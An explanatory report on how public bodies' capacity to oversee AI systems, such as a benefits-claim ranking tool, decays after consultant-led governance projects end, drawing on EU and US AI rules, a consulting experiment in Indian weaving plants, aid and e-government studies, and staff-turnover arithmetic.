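# Decay of oversight capacity after consultant-led governance projects end

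## Human oversight of public-sector AI and what a governance project leaves behind

Public bodies use AI systems to rank benefit claims, prioritise housing applications and sort emergency calls. Human oversight, in which people watch a system and step in when it goes wrong, is one safeguard against errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to someone, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

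Setting up human oversight of an AI system takes expertise that many public bodies lack, so they often hire it. A consultant-led governance project is a time-limited project in which outside experts design or run the rules, tools and training for overseeing a system. It ends with the handover, when the public body takes over the work. The AI system usually stays in use for years afterward. Control over it then depends on the body's oversight capacity, meaning the staff, skills, authority, information, routines and money that let people notice the system's errors, correct its outputs and stop it. This capacity can shrink after the experts leave, and the loss is easy to miss because the system keeps producing outputs.

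### Overseeing a tool that ranks claims

A hypothetical benefits office receives 4,000 claims a month. A tool bought from a supplier scores each claim for the likelihood of error or fraud. A team of checkers reviews the 400 claims with the highest scores and can pay them, ask for documents or refuse them. The other 3,600 go straight to payment.

To measure how well the tool works, the office can start by counting how many of the 400 flagged claims contained an error. Finding errors among the 3,600 unflagged claims is harder, because no checker sees them unless somebody draws a random sample and checks it by hand. Checking 150 claims a month at half an hour each would take 75 hours, or about half a full-time post, and most of those claims would have nothing wrong. If 2 per cent of unflagged claims contain an error, the sample would turn up about three a month. If the error rate doubled, the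 expected count would rise to six, but even at the original rate about one month in twelve would show six or more by chance. Over a quarter, the doubled rate would produce about 18 errors against an expected nine, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The sample is therefore worth having only if someone keeps it going through the busy months.

To understand a single output, such as a score of 87, a checker needs to know what the number measures, which inputs pushed it up, and where those inputs are weak. For example, if the employer file arrives six weeks late, everyone who has just changed jobs looks suspicious. Some of this knowledge comes from the supplier's instructions and some from years of handling claims.

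An override is a human decision that departs from the AI system's output, in this case by clearing a flagged claim or pulling up one that the tool ranked low. The checker may have the formal right to override the tool but rarely use it. A daily target will push her towards following the tool if that takes one click and an override takes a form and a supervisor's signature. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, will push her the same way.

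Stopping the tool may be the simplest task technically, but claims keep arriving, so the office needs another way to choose which 400 to check, perhaps the old rules or a random draw, and staff who can work that way. A manager who discovers a fault and has no fallback must choose between a faulty ranking and none, and will be tempted to keep the faulty one.

To get the tool repaired, the office must describe the fault well enough for the supplier to reproduce it, hold a contract that obliges the supplier to act, and test the fix before switching the tool back on. British councils already find this hard. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people about AI in UK public services. One interviewee described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors" because they send feedback with no guarantee of a timely response.

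The needs of the five tasks differ more than a job title such as "AI oversight lead" suggests.

| Task | People | Skill | Authority | Information | Routine | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See performance | Analyst, checkers | Sampling, basic statistics | Right to pull any claim | Scores and outcomes for all claims | Monthly sample | About half a post |
| Understand an output | Checkers | Benefit rules, the tool's weak spots | Right to question the supplier | Inputs behind each score | Briefing after every update | Training for new starters |
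| Override | Checkers, supervisor | Judging a file apart from its score | Final say on the claim | The full claim file | Recorded reasons that someone reads | Enough time per claim |
| Stop | Named manager, deputy | Running the fallback | Power to act the same day | Alarms, complaints, incidents | Rehearsal | Extra hours while the tool is off |
| Repair | Contract manager, tester | Writing a fault report, testing a fix | Contractual right to a fix | Logs, test cases, documentation | Retest before return to use | Maintenance and change fees |

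One entry in a row cannot make up for the loss of another. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. This implies that if the manager who could switch off the benefits office's tool retires and nobody inherits that power, the office may be unable to stop the tool even if it keeps five-sixths of what it needs to do so.

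### What the consultants hand over

Suppose the office hires a consulting firm for nine months, and the firm delivers an inventory of AI systems, a policy, an impact-assessment template, a round of training, a dashboard and a committee. Rules for public-sector AI encourage such packages because they require specific documents. The law firm Wiley's alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists compliance plans, updated policies and updated inventories among the steps US agencies must take. A contractor can finish each of these by a fixed date, and a client can sign for it.

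Governance documents such as inventories and policies are useful. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such governance tools "intermediate instruments" and considers them necessary for turning high-level principles into structures and procedures. An office without an inventory may not know which AI tools it runs. Policies are especially good for assigning authority, since one sentence can give a named post the power to switch off the ranking tool.

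Most of the other needs continue after the document is delivered. The inventory is correct at handover but goes out of date with the supplier's next release, unless updating it is somebody's job. Training helps only the people who attend, not a checker who joins a year later. The dashboard probably shows what happened to the 400 flagged claims, since the office has those results anyway, but it can show the errors among the other 3,600 only while someone keeps drawing the sample. A committee provides some routine, but it can only discuss the papers that somebody writes for it, and during the project a consultant wrote them. The EU's AI Office must now produce its own questionnaire for the same purpose as the impact-assessment template, but people who know the tool well enough to fill it in are scarce.

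None of the six deliverables includes funding for later years. The public body has to pay for the half post for sampling, the repeat training and the supplier's fees from its recurrent budget, the money it receives every year for running costs. The consultants have no say over that budget.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), states that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It instead calls for a named reviewer, decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Consultants can write down the first four, but the record is created only after they leave, and only if staff keep it.

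The organisations that receive the deliverables also have their own habits. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The agencies did governance work in response to events such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment, and generally did not treat it as continuing after a project was approved. Only one official knew of an AI-specific governance body with formal authority in their own organisation. Staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and tended to see the oversight of imperfect tools as one more burden. The sample is small, and the lead researcher recruited the officials through an AI course he coordinated, so they probably came from agencies that take more interest in AI than most. Continuing governance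 may be even less common in other agencies.

### Legal duties while the system is in use

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and halt the system. These requirements cover four of the benefits office's five tasks, but not repair.

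The office is a deployer, the Act's term for a body that uses a system under its own authority. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. They must tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU database.

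These duties do not specify how many staff are needed, how many hours they should spend on each claim or how often they should refresh their skills, and the article expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months. An office that keeps them only that long cannot reconstruct how its checkers behaved over the full year after the consultants left.

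A tool that only ranks claims for checking may count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) puts a nearly identical system in that category, one that flags benefit applications for possible irregularities or fraud before a case handler takes over, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. A tool that only routes an application to the right desk falls outside the category. The Commission's reading carries weight, but it acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

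The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in establishing national authorities, and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefits. For a system already in use on that date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits office installed its tool in 2026 and the consultants leave in mid-2027, three years could pass after the handover before the law requires competent overseers. A significant redesign would bring the duties forward, which gives the supplier a reason to keep repairs small.

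A weaker duty already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but under the amended article they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect access to critical government services, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. They must also provide oversight training, safeguards for human intervention and a remedy or appeal for the people affected, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies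 on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, by the law firm Hunton. An agency must also plan how to discontinue a system that performs poorly, and must stop using one whose risks it cannot properly mitigate. The deadline for documenting compliance fell in April 2026, since JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* puts it at 365 days after the memo was issued.

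The memo applies to federal agencies but not to a benefits office run by a state or county. It also allows waivers, which agencies must report and publish. An American agency can therefore lose a safeguard through an official decision as well as through neglect. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

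### Evidence from consulting, e-government and aid

Finding out whether oversight lasts requires studying it over years, but interviews such as those of Schmitz and colleagues capture a single moment. Lyu and colleagues did their interviews over one summer, and neither team compared an office before and after a handover. In their review of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues found researchers still calling for longitudinal evaluations, which study the same place repeatedly over time.

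Older forms of outside help have had more time to produce evidence. Management consultants install routines in a firm and leave. Contractors build an e-government system and hand it to a ministry, and aid donors pay for advisers and training until the project closes. In all these cases, outsiders with temporary money set up something that insiders must later staff and fund, as the benefits office must. Aid agencies are also a useful source because they commonly give a project a completion rating, which judges its success when it closes, and for some projects they commission an ex-post evaluation some years later. Comparing the two gives some idea of how far success at closing predicts later success.

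The comparison is weak in several places, and the weaknesses do not all bias it in the same direction. Much of the consulting evidence comes from private firms. A factory that lets a quality routine lapse loses money through scrap and lost orders, whereas a benefits office that drops its monthly sample saves half a post, and the harm falls on claimants who never see the ranking. Evidence from firms may therefore understate how much oversight capacity government bodies lose.

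Aid evaluations mostly cover poorer states, which have smaller budgets and fewer trained staff, so they may overstate the loss of oversight capacity in a rich country's national agency. The difference is smaller than it looks for local government, since UK councils often lack the funding and technical capacity to carry out national policy on responsible AI, according to Lyu and colleagues.

E-government studies describe older technology. A payroll system that calculated correctly last year will mostly do so this year, but an AI tool can lose accuracy as the population of claimants changes, or behave differently after the supplier replaces the underlying model. Its overseers therefore have to keep learning to oversee it as well as they did before.

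The best reason to expect AI oversight to last longer than a typical aid project is that the law requires it, whereas no statute obliges a factory to keep its consultants' routines. In the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, well-established governance generally existed only where the law demanded it, and the data protection officers required by EU law could veto projects. But those officers hold a dedicated post. An agency could satisfy Article 26 of the EU AI Act, at least on paper, by adding oversight to the duties of a checker who already has a full caseload.

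Survival rates from these fields are therefore poor predictors for any particular AI system. The mechanisms behind them carry over better, since an organization loses a trained checker's skill when she resigns, whether she checked a payroll system or a ranking model.

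## How much survives after outside implementers leave

Measuring how much of a project survives requires measuring the same thing before the outsiders arrive, when they leave, and again some years later. Few studies include the last measurement. One that does covers a group of weaving plants near Mumbai, where consultants worked between 2008 and 2010 and economists returned in 2017. The three measurements can be used to calculate a decay rate, the share of a project's remaining gain that disappears each year. Studies of aid and e-government cover organisations more like public bodies, but their measurements are much weaker.

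### A consulting experiment in Indian weaving plants

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton fabric. The firms averaged about 270 employees, which is large by Indian standards, and 20 years in business. The researchers looked at 38 management practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording quality defects, maintaining machines before they break and tracking yarn stocks. A plant's score was the share of these practices that it used.

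Before the consultants came, the plants kept plenty of records but made little use of them. Of the plants that later got the most help, 93 per cent recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily, and none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

The consultants worked in 20 of the 28 plants, and the amount of help each firm received was random. All 20 plants got a month of diagnosis and a set of recommendations. Six got little more than that. In the other 14, a consultant stayed for four more months to set up procedures with the managers and adjust those procedures until employees could carry them out. A public body that buys a report is roughly in the position of the six advice-only plants, while one whose consultants work alongside its staff is closer to the other 14.

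The researchers collected data until November 2011 and came back in January 2017 with the same consulting firm. All 17 firms agreed to take part. Three of the 14 assisted plants had closed or merged into others by then, so the long-run comparison covers 11 assisted plants and six advice-only ones.

The assisted plants' average score rose from 0.25 to 0.60 by the end of the first study, then fell to 0.46 by 2017. The advice-only plants' average rose from 0.28 to 0.40, then fell to 0.32. Every assisted plant improved at first and later slipped, so none showed the self-sustaining improvement that admirers of Toyota's management methods would have predicted.

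Bloom and colleagues conclude that the advantage of hands-on help held steady, at 20.6 percentage points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017 after adjusting for the plants' starting scores. Without that adjustment, the gap in average scores fell from 20 points (0.60 versus 0.40) to 14 (0.46 versus 0.32). There were too few plants to tell whether the advantage shrank, but it was still substantial in 2017.

The people who ran the project had expected worse results. Before the return visit, three consultants and four researchers each wrote down a forecast, and on average they predicted a score of 0.40 for the assisted plants and 0.29 for the advice-only plants. Two of the researchers had worked at a leading consulting firm where the common view was that such improvements last about three years.

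The firms' other plants held up better still. The consultants never worked in them, but executives copied practices from the plants that had received help. In the assisted firms, these other plants averaged 0.47 in both 2011 and 2017, although they dropped 6.6 per cent of practices and added 6.9 per cent between those years.

Evidence from other firms is mixed. Bloom and colleagues cite two experiments, one among tailors in Ghana and one in Tanzania, in which smaller firms received light consulting and gradually gave up the new practices over three years. They also cite Italian firms that took part in Marshall Plan management training trips to the United States in the 1950s. Those firms did better over the next fifteen years than firms that applied but did not go.

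### The yearly rate of loss

If an organisation loses the same share of its remaining gain every year, then

remaining gain = initial gain × (1 − d)^t

where d is the decay rate and t is the number of years. Solving for d gives

d = 1 − (remaining gain ÷ initial gain)^(1/t)

The assisted plants gained 0.35 and still had 0.21 of that in 2017. The advice-only plants gained 0.12 and still had 0.04. Bloom and colleagues put the decay rates at about 6 and 13 per cent a year, which is correct if the decline took eight years. But eight years is roughly the time since the consultants started, and the scores of 0.60 and 0.40 from which the plants declined date from 2011. The decline therefore took about six years, or a little over five counting from November 2011 to January 2017, so the annual rates were higher than the published ones.

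| | Assisted plants | Advice-only plants |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gain | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Gain remaining in 2017 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Share of gain kept | 60% | 33% |
| Yearly loss if t = 8 years | 6% | 13% |
| Yearly loss if t = 6 years | 8% | 17% |
| Yearly loss from November 2011 to January 2017 | 9% | 19% |

In the original data, the assisted plants' gain was 38 points in August 2010 and fell by three points over the next year, a loss of 8 per cent, the same as the six-year rate. This is only a partial check, because consultants were still collecting data and giving light advice during that year. Plants left entirely alone might have declined faster.

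The total loss also depends on what is counted. Bloom and colleagues report in the text of their paper that the assisted plants lost 40 per cent of their gain, or 0.14 of 0.35. In the abstract, however, they write that the plants had dropped "about half" of the practices they adopted, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) kept that wording in the journal version of *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The researchers do not explain the difference, but the most likely explanation is that the 40 per cent is a net figure. Between 2011 and 2017 the assisted plants dropped 16.7 per cent of all practices and added 2.6 per cent, a net fall of 14 points. The dropped practices alone amount to 48 per cent of the original gain. The larger figure is the better guide for an office that oversees an AI tool, because a new routine for one task does not replace a lost routine for another.

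The rate for the advice-only plants is sensitive to small changes in the remaining gain. Six plants with 38 practices each make 228 possible entries, so a remaining gain of 0.04 amounts to about nine practices. If the gain were 0.03 or 0.05, the six-year rate would be 21 or 14 per cent instead of 17. Bloom and colleagues suggest that small improvements may be less stable than large ones because management practices support one another, but say the difference could be noise.

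The formula also assumes a constant rate of loss, which cannot be tested with only two scores per group. Some practices survived everywhere while others disappeared almost completely. That would normally cause fast losses early and slow ones later, but the 8 per cent loss in the first year does not suggest this pattern.

The benefits office whose consultants leave in mid-2027 would have three years before EU law may require competent overseers. At the six-year rates, it would lose roughly 23 per cent of its gain in that time, or roughly 42 per cent if the consultants had only given advice.

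### Practices that lasted and practices that lapsed

Losses varied widely across the 38 practices. The table shows how many plants adopted each listed practice during the project and how many had dropped it by 2017.

| Practice | Adopted | Later dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Recording quality defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Monitoring the age of yarn stock | 11 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
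| Daily meetings on production efficiency | 19 | 3 |
| Daily monitoring of defects | 16 | 6 |
| Analysis and action plan based on defect records | 14 | 7 |
| Daily meetings on defects | 13 | 7 |
| Operating procedures on display for quality staff | 11 | 10 |
| Written procedures on display for weaving and related steps | 7 | 7 |

Plants kept recording defects after many had stopped reviewing the records. In the assisted firms, the share of plants that sorted defects by type rose from 25 per cent in 2008 to 95 per cent by 2017. The share with an analysis and action plan based on those records rose from 5 to 70 per cent but had fallen to 30 per cent by 2017. Many plants thus had better records than before the project but had drifted back towards doing little about the defects they recorded.

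Most plants kept their daily meetings on production efficiency, so the effort of a daily routine does not fully explain why other routines lapsed. Bloom and colleagues note that the daily routines most closely tied to keeping machines running were quite persistent. A stopped loom costs money immediately and everyone on the floor can see it, whereas cancelling a meeting about defects saves time that day and the damage appears later.

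The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests by analogy that an AI system's logs may outlast the meetings at which people read them. Software writes the logs automatically, and EU law requires deployers to keep them. Reading them takes staff time every month and often turns up nothing. A benefits office could fail to notice that its checkers had almost stopped overriding the tool, even with a complete record showing it. Its weekly meeting about the claims backlog would probably survive, because a growing backlog brings complaints at once.

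Displayed procedures were the least likely to survive, but losing them may have done little harm, because an employee who has learned a procedure no longer needs it on the wall. An evaluator who counted notices would have underestimated what plant employees still knew how to do in 2017, and might have overestimated what they knew in 2011.

Directors and plant managers in the assisted plants gave different reasons for dropping practices than those in the advice-only plants. In the assisted plants, they attributed 9.9 of the 16.7 percentage points of dropped practices to the arrival of a new plant manager, 3.9 to directors having less time for the plant, and 2.9 to a judgement that the practice was not worth having. In the advice-only plants, that judgement was the most common reason, at 5.3 of 10.7 points, while new managers accounted for only 1.8.

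Four months of joint work may have convinced the managers of assisted plants that the practices were useful, and the practices would then have depended on those managers staying. Managers who had received only a list of recommendations may have been less convinced. The numbers are small, though, and come from interviews about decisions sometimes made years earlier.

Familiar practices lasted better than unfamiliar ones. The researchers estimated that a practice every plant used in 2008 did 9.5 points better between 2011 and 2017 than one no plant used. If the same holds for AI oversight, a monthly random sample of unflagged claims is more likely to be dropped than an ordinary supervisor's check, because fewer offices have ever drawn such a sample.

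The firms' productivity did not show which practices they had dropped. The researchers estimated that in 2017 the assisted firms had 51 per cent more looms per employee than they would have had without hands-on help, and from this they calculated a 35 per cent advantage in labour productivity. The firms had evidently kept enough of the valuable practices to benefit, but an owner who watched only productivity would not have known that half the plants with defect meetings had stopped holding them. Similarly, a benefits office that judges its AI tool by the number of claims processed would not know if its oversight practices had lapsed.

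### Completion ratings and later checks

The researchers' return to Mumbai depended on an unusually flexible grant. One of them, David McKenzie, explains in the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?* that the Bank ties much of its evaluation funding to the project cycle, which leaves no money to study what happens after a project ends.

Donors rarely checked whether the benefits of education projects in Indonesia lasted. *Were donors serious about the sustainability of benefits from projects?* (Robert Cannon, Devpolicy Blog, 2025) draws on donors' reports about 114 projects since 1971. Donors rated 82 per cent of the projects successful and, before completion, judged 59 per cent likely to bring lasting benefits. They checked only 23 projects, a fifth of the total, at least two years after completion, and found lasting benefits in 12 of them (52 per cent).

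These percentages measure different things. A project can earn a good completion rating for building every classroom it promised, even if the district cannot afford to staff them. Donors also rated all 114 projects but went back to only 23, so the 30-point difference between 82 and 52 per cent does not measure a loss over time.

Twenty-three projects are too few for a precise estimate. If the donors had picked them at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of projects with lasting benefits would run from about 33 to 71 per cent. That range excludes 82 per cent but includes 59, so the later checks do not prove that the donors' forecasts were too optimistic.

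A bigger problem is that the donors did not randomly choose which projects to check. According to Cannon (2026), in *Educational change*, the Asian Development Bank funded 27 of the 114 projects but made 11 of the 23 checks. The World Bank checked four of its 44 projects, and Australia checked one of 25. The 52 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the Asian Development Bank's projects and how it judged them.

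Donors may also prefer to revisit projects they are proud of, which would inflate the result, or ones they are worried about, which would lower it. The true share could be anything from 11 per cent, if none of the 91 unchecked projects lasted, to 90 per cent, if all did. Cannon also warns that donors' reports lack independence and may be biased.

Cannon's earlier count from the same research, in *The Sustainability of Benefits from Educational Development Projects in Indonesia 1971-2017*, covered 91 projects. Donors had checked 22 of them for lasting benefits and found such benefits in 11. The larger review added 23 projects but only one more donor check.

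Cannon's earlier count also lists donors' own forecasts for projects of all kinds. The US aid agency expected benefits to last in 11 per cent of 212 projects in a 1988 review, and its Australian counterpart in 67 per cent of 162 projects in 2011. Projects may have improved in between, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different standards for judging whether benefits were likely to last.

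At least one Indonesian project did much better. *Built to Last*, a study of rural preschools, found that 92 per cent were still open three years after project funding ended. The preschools had planned for the end of funding by considering six factors, including finances and parental involvement, and each factor predicted survival. The few that closed had struggled to find money and staff. Staying open is an easier test than continuing to deliver benefits, since a preschool can stay open while its teaching gets worse.

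All of these projects had a planned end, so they offer little guidance on what happens when a funder leaves abruptly, as the United States did when it withdrew aid in 2025.

### E-government and government finance systems

Government computer systems built by outside contractors should be the closest precedent for AI tools, but the best-known failure rates for these systems are old and started as educated guesses.

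At a workshop in 1998, Richard Heeks, who studied government computing at the University of Manchester, offered a "guesstimate" that up to 80 per cent of public-sector IT applications could be regarded as failures (Heeks 1998, *Information Technology, Government and Development*). He counted systems that never worked, systems that missed some of their goals and pilots that nobody could repeat on a larger scale. He also included what he called sustainability failures, in which people abandon a system after it has worked for a short while, for example when the donors, internal champions or consultants move on. Only these last failures are decay after a handover, and Heeks gave no separate figure for them.

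*Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (Heeks, 2003) estimated that 35 per cent of e-government projects in developing and transitional countries were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. Heeks blamed the failures on large gaps between a project's design and conditions on the ground.

*Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* (2011), a reposted text from a Manchester-based information exchange on e-government, also presents the three percentages as estimates. The exchange drew on research in Manchester and at partner institutions, discussions on an email list, and more than thirty specially commissioned cases. These sources are useful for finding out why projects fail, but they cannot support a precise failure rate because the cases were not a random sample of all e-government projects.

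Later writers made the estimate sound firmer than it was. *Organizational Change Contributions to E-Government Project Transitions* cites Heeks for a survey that "revealed" total or partial failure in as many as 85 per cent of projects, a figure that is the sum of his 35 and 50 per cent estimates.

An evaluation of the World Bank's work on information and communications technology found that only 30 per cent of projects to widen access in underserved areas had met their objectives, according to a post on the Bank's research blog. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) disputes a claim that 80 per cent of the Bank's spending had failed, pointing out that the finding concerned only these projects.

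Heeks's percentages are therefore historical and a poor basis for forecasting how an AI tool will fare today. His general pessimism has held up better. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (2025) cites recent research finding that technology projects for development still fail more often than they succeed, with little change over time.

Whether a project seems to have survived can depend on when it is evaluated. *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021) describes a Tanzanian web portal meant to be the main channel of information between citizens and the government. The government launched it in 2009, revamped it in 2014 and later abandoned it. An evaluator who checked it two years after the launch, the minimum interval in Cannon's review, would have found a working portal.

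Other systems never worked properly, though they can look like cases of decay. Nyansiro and colleagues report that Tanzania's National Health Insurance Fund accepted an electronic claims system that lacked critical features. Staff had to carry out essential steps by hand, and it took another project to fix the problems. Thailand launched a smart-card project in 2003 and dropped it in 2006, after producing cards that could not work electronically. An ex-post evaluation would have given both projects lower ratings, although neither had lost a capacity it once had.

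Cases like these may be common. Nyansiro and colleagues reviewed 64 studies and sorted the causes of failure into 18 groups. The groups with the most root causes were poorly specified requirements, poor project management and missing features, which usually arise before the handover. *Achieving Sustainability of e-Government Projects in Developing Nations* reports that end users in Sri Lanka do not use most of the completed e-government systems. It attributes success to user involvement and step-by-step deployment, based on a comparison of only four projects.

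Part of the gap between completion ratings and later findings must therefore come from generous ratings, not only from later decay. The two problems need different remedies in AI oversight. If the benefits office's dashboard never showed errors among unflagged claims, the office needed a stricter test before accepting it. If the dashboard showed those errors for a year and then stopped, the office needed someone to keep drawing the sample.

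Evidence on government finance systems, which computerise budgets and accounts, is no stronger. Combaz (2015), in *Implementing integrated financial management information systems*, found very little rigorous research on low-income countries. A small group of authors and donors, who often cited one another, produced much of the research. Uganda's system was judged a success in one 2009 study and a failure in another. A survival rate can't be calculated from this evidence, and it would still miss cases such as Malawi's, where controls stayed in the system but officials did not apply them.

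The largest set of e-government ratings comes from the World Bank, which analysed 530 projects it had funded in more than 100 countries and found better results where government institutions were stronger. The pattern remains after accounting for national income, according to a separate World Bank post. The ratings are the Bank's own evaluations of its projects, so they cannot show how many systems were still in use years later. They do suggest that a country's wealth only partly predicts how well its public bodies will handle a new system.

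The reasons that donors give for short-lived systems resemble those of the weaving firms. The Asian Development Bank's *Information Technology Development Project* lists inadequate financial plans and a lack of trained staff, ownership and support from leaders. In Ethiopia, whose finance system Combaz treats as a success, senior officials mainly secured funding at critical moments, accepted their chief technical adviser's advice and monitored progress. The commitment of middle managers made the system work. The weaving plants similarly relied on their managers, and lost many of the new practices when those managers left.

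## Staff turnover and the loss of checking skills

The weaving plants dropped practices when new managers took over, and a public body can lose oversight capacity the same way when trained people leave. It can also lose capacity while everyone stays, which a staff list won't show. People who work with an AI system every day may check it less carefully or forget how to do the work without it.

### How fast a trained group shrinks

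Suppose the consultants trained ten people at the benefits office, and a fifth of the remaining trained staff leave each year. After t years,

share remaining = (1 − q)^t

where q is the yearly turnover. With q at 0.2, 51 per cent of the group remain after three years and 33 per cent after five, so the office would have about five of its ten trained people and then about three. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and it has to cover everyone who stops overseeing the tool. A checker who transfers to the housing department still works for the same employer, but the benefits office has lost her as surely as if she had resigned.

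Turnover is more worrying for tasks that only one or two people can do. Only a named manager and a deputy have the power to stop the tool. Each has a 49 per cent chance of leaving within three years. If they leave independently, the chance that both have gone by then is 0.49 × 0.49, or 24 per cent, rising to 45 per cent after five years.

| Yearly turnover | Trained staff left after 3 years | Trained staff left after 5 years | Chance that both of two overseers have gone after 3 years | Same, after 5 years |
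|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 7% | 17% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 24% | 45% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 43% | 69% |

Treating the two departures as independent is generous, because a reorganisation or a better-paying employer nearby can take both people at once. If the two always left together, the chance of losing both within three years would be 49 per cent, so the true figure at this turnover probably lies between 24 and 49 per cent. With a third trained person, the chance of losing all three would be 12 per cent, again assuming independence.

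Some routines need two people with different skills. The monthly sample of unflagged claims requires an analyst who can draw it and a checker who can work through it. There is a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them has left within three years.

The office will normally fill the vacancies, so its headcount may look healthy while the number of trained staff falls. The replacements also may not take up their predecessors' unfinished work. The Indian city of Kochi decided one June to hand its troubled e-governance project to a state agency, which first needed a status report on the existing system. The Hindu's *Corpn. e-governance project fails to take off* reports that the city corporation's secretary, who owed the agency the report, went into quarantine. Another official covered the post on top of other duties, and then the deputy secretary took over. Nearly four months after the decision,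 the agency still had no report.

### Transferred officials in Tamil Nadu

A better-documented case is Sustainable Access in Rural India, a project that set up internet kiosks in villages around the town of Melur in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Villagers could use them to apply for birth certificates, income certificates or old-age pensions without first travelling to a government office. According to the Indian magazine eGov, the government services began in November 2001 and had ended by December 2002, although some of the kiosks' private services continued.

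The magazine summarises a 2006 study by Rajendra Kumar and Michael Best, *Impact and Sustainability of e-Government Services in Developing Countries*, which compared 12 villages that had kiosks with 72 that did not. While the services lasted, applications for birth certificates and pensions rose, and villagers saved time and money. But officials had too little training in delivering services electronically, and the administration frequently transferred those with technical expertise. Lower-level officials supported the project only as long as its original champions were in office.

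Kumar and Best also found causes other than transfers. Some officials opposed the kiosks because they feared losing authority, some government offices had no internet connection, and nobody properly monitored the services. With so many causes in one small area, it's impossible to say how long the services would have lasted if the trained officials had stayed.

The skills may have disappeared so quickly because the local government office could function without them. It had a computer but still kept handwritten registers of the applications that came from the kiosks. According to eGov, the project changed how applications arrived but not how the office processed them. An official who inherited the job without the training could therefore keep working in the old way. The benefits office would likewise keep functioning if a new checker simply accepted the tool's ranking.

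The loss did not show in the number of kiosks. Kumar and Best, in *Social Impact and Diffusion of Telecenter Use*, counted 39 kiosks in mid-2003 and 77 a year later, so the network nearly doubled after the government services had reportedly ended. They still list e-government among the kiosks' services. Either some applications continued, or the list described what the kiosks were meant to provide.

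*Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (Best and Kumar, 2008) reports that 32 of 36 privately run kiosks had closed by May 2005, while most of the 42 run by a local charity were still operating. Private kiosks lasted longer if the owner had previous computer training or employed a trained operator, but the best predictor of a kiosk's lifespan was the owner's satisfaction with the company that provided technical support. Of the operators interviewed, 85 per cent named finances as a major cause of closure.

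Kurian's *Tambaram municipality is e governed* describes a touch screen and a website that would let residents of Tambaram, a town 24 kilometres from Chennai, check tax records and obtain certificates without visiting the municipal office. A charity set up the equipment and hosted the website, and the municipality raised the two million rupees needed from the public. The municipality had already set up six payment centres around the town, but at the time of the article only one centre and one touch screen were active, both at the municipal office. The website also included a page on the progress of public works, which municipal officials had to update themselves. The article dates from the launch, so it doesn't cover whether officials kept updating the page or whether anyone taught their successors how.

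The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report (Urban Local Bodies) for the year ended 31 March 2005* covers computerisation in the state's municipalities more broadly a few years later, though it doesn't single out Tambaram. It examined 20 of the 102 municipalities that were due to use a common set of programs for 18 functions, such as property tax and trade licences. Eight years after the work began, municipalities were using the programs for five or six of these functions on average. Most of the shortfall therefore came from functions that municipalities had never started using, rather than from decay.

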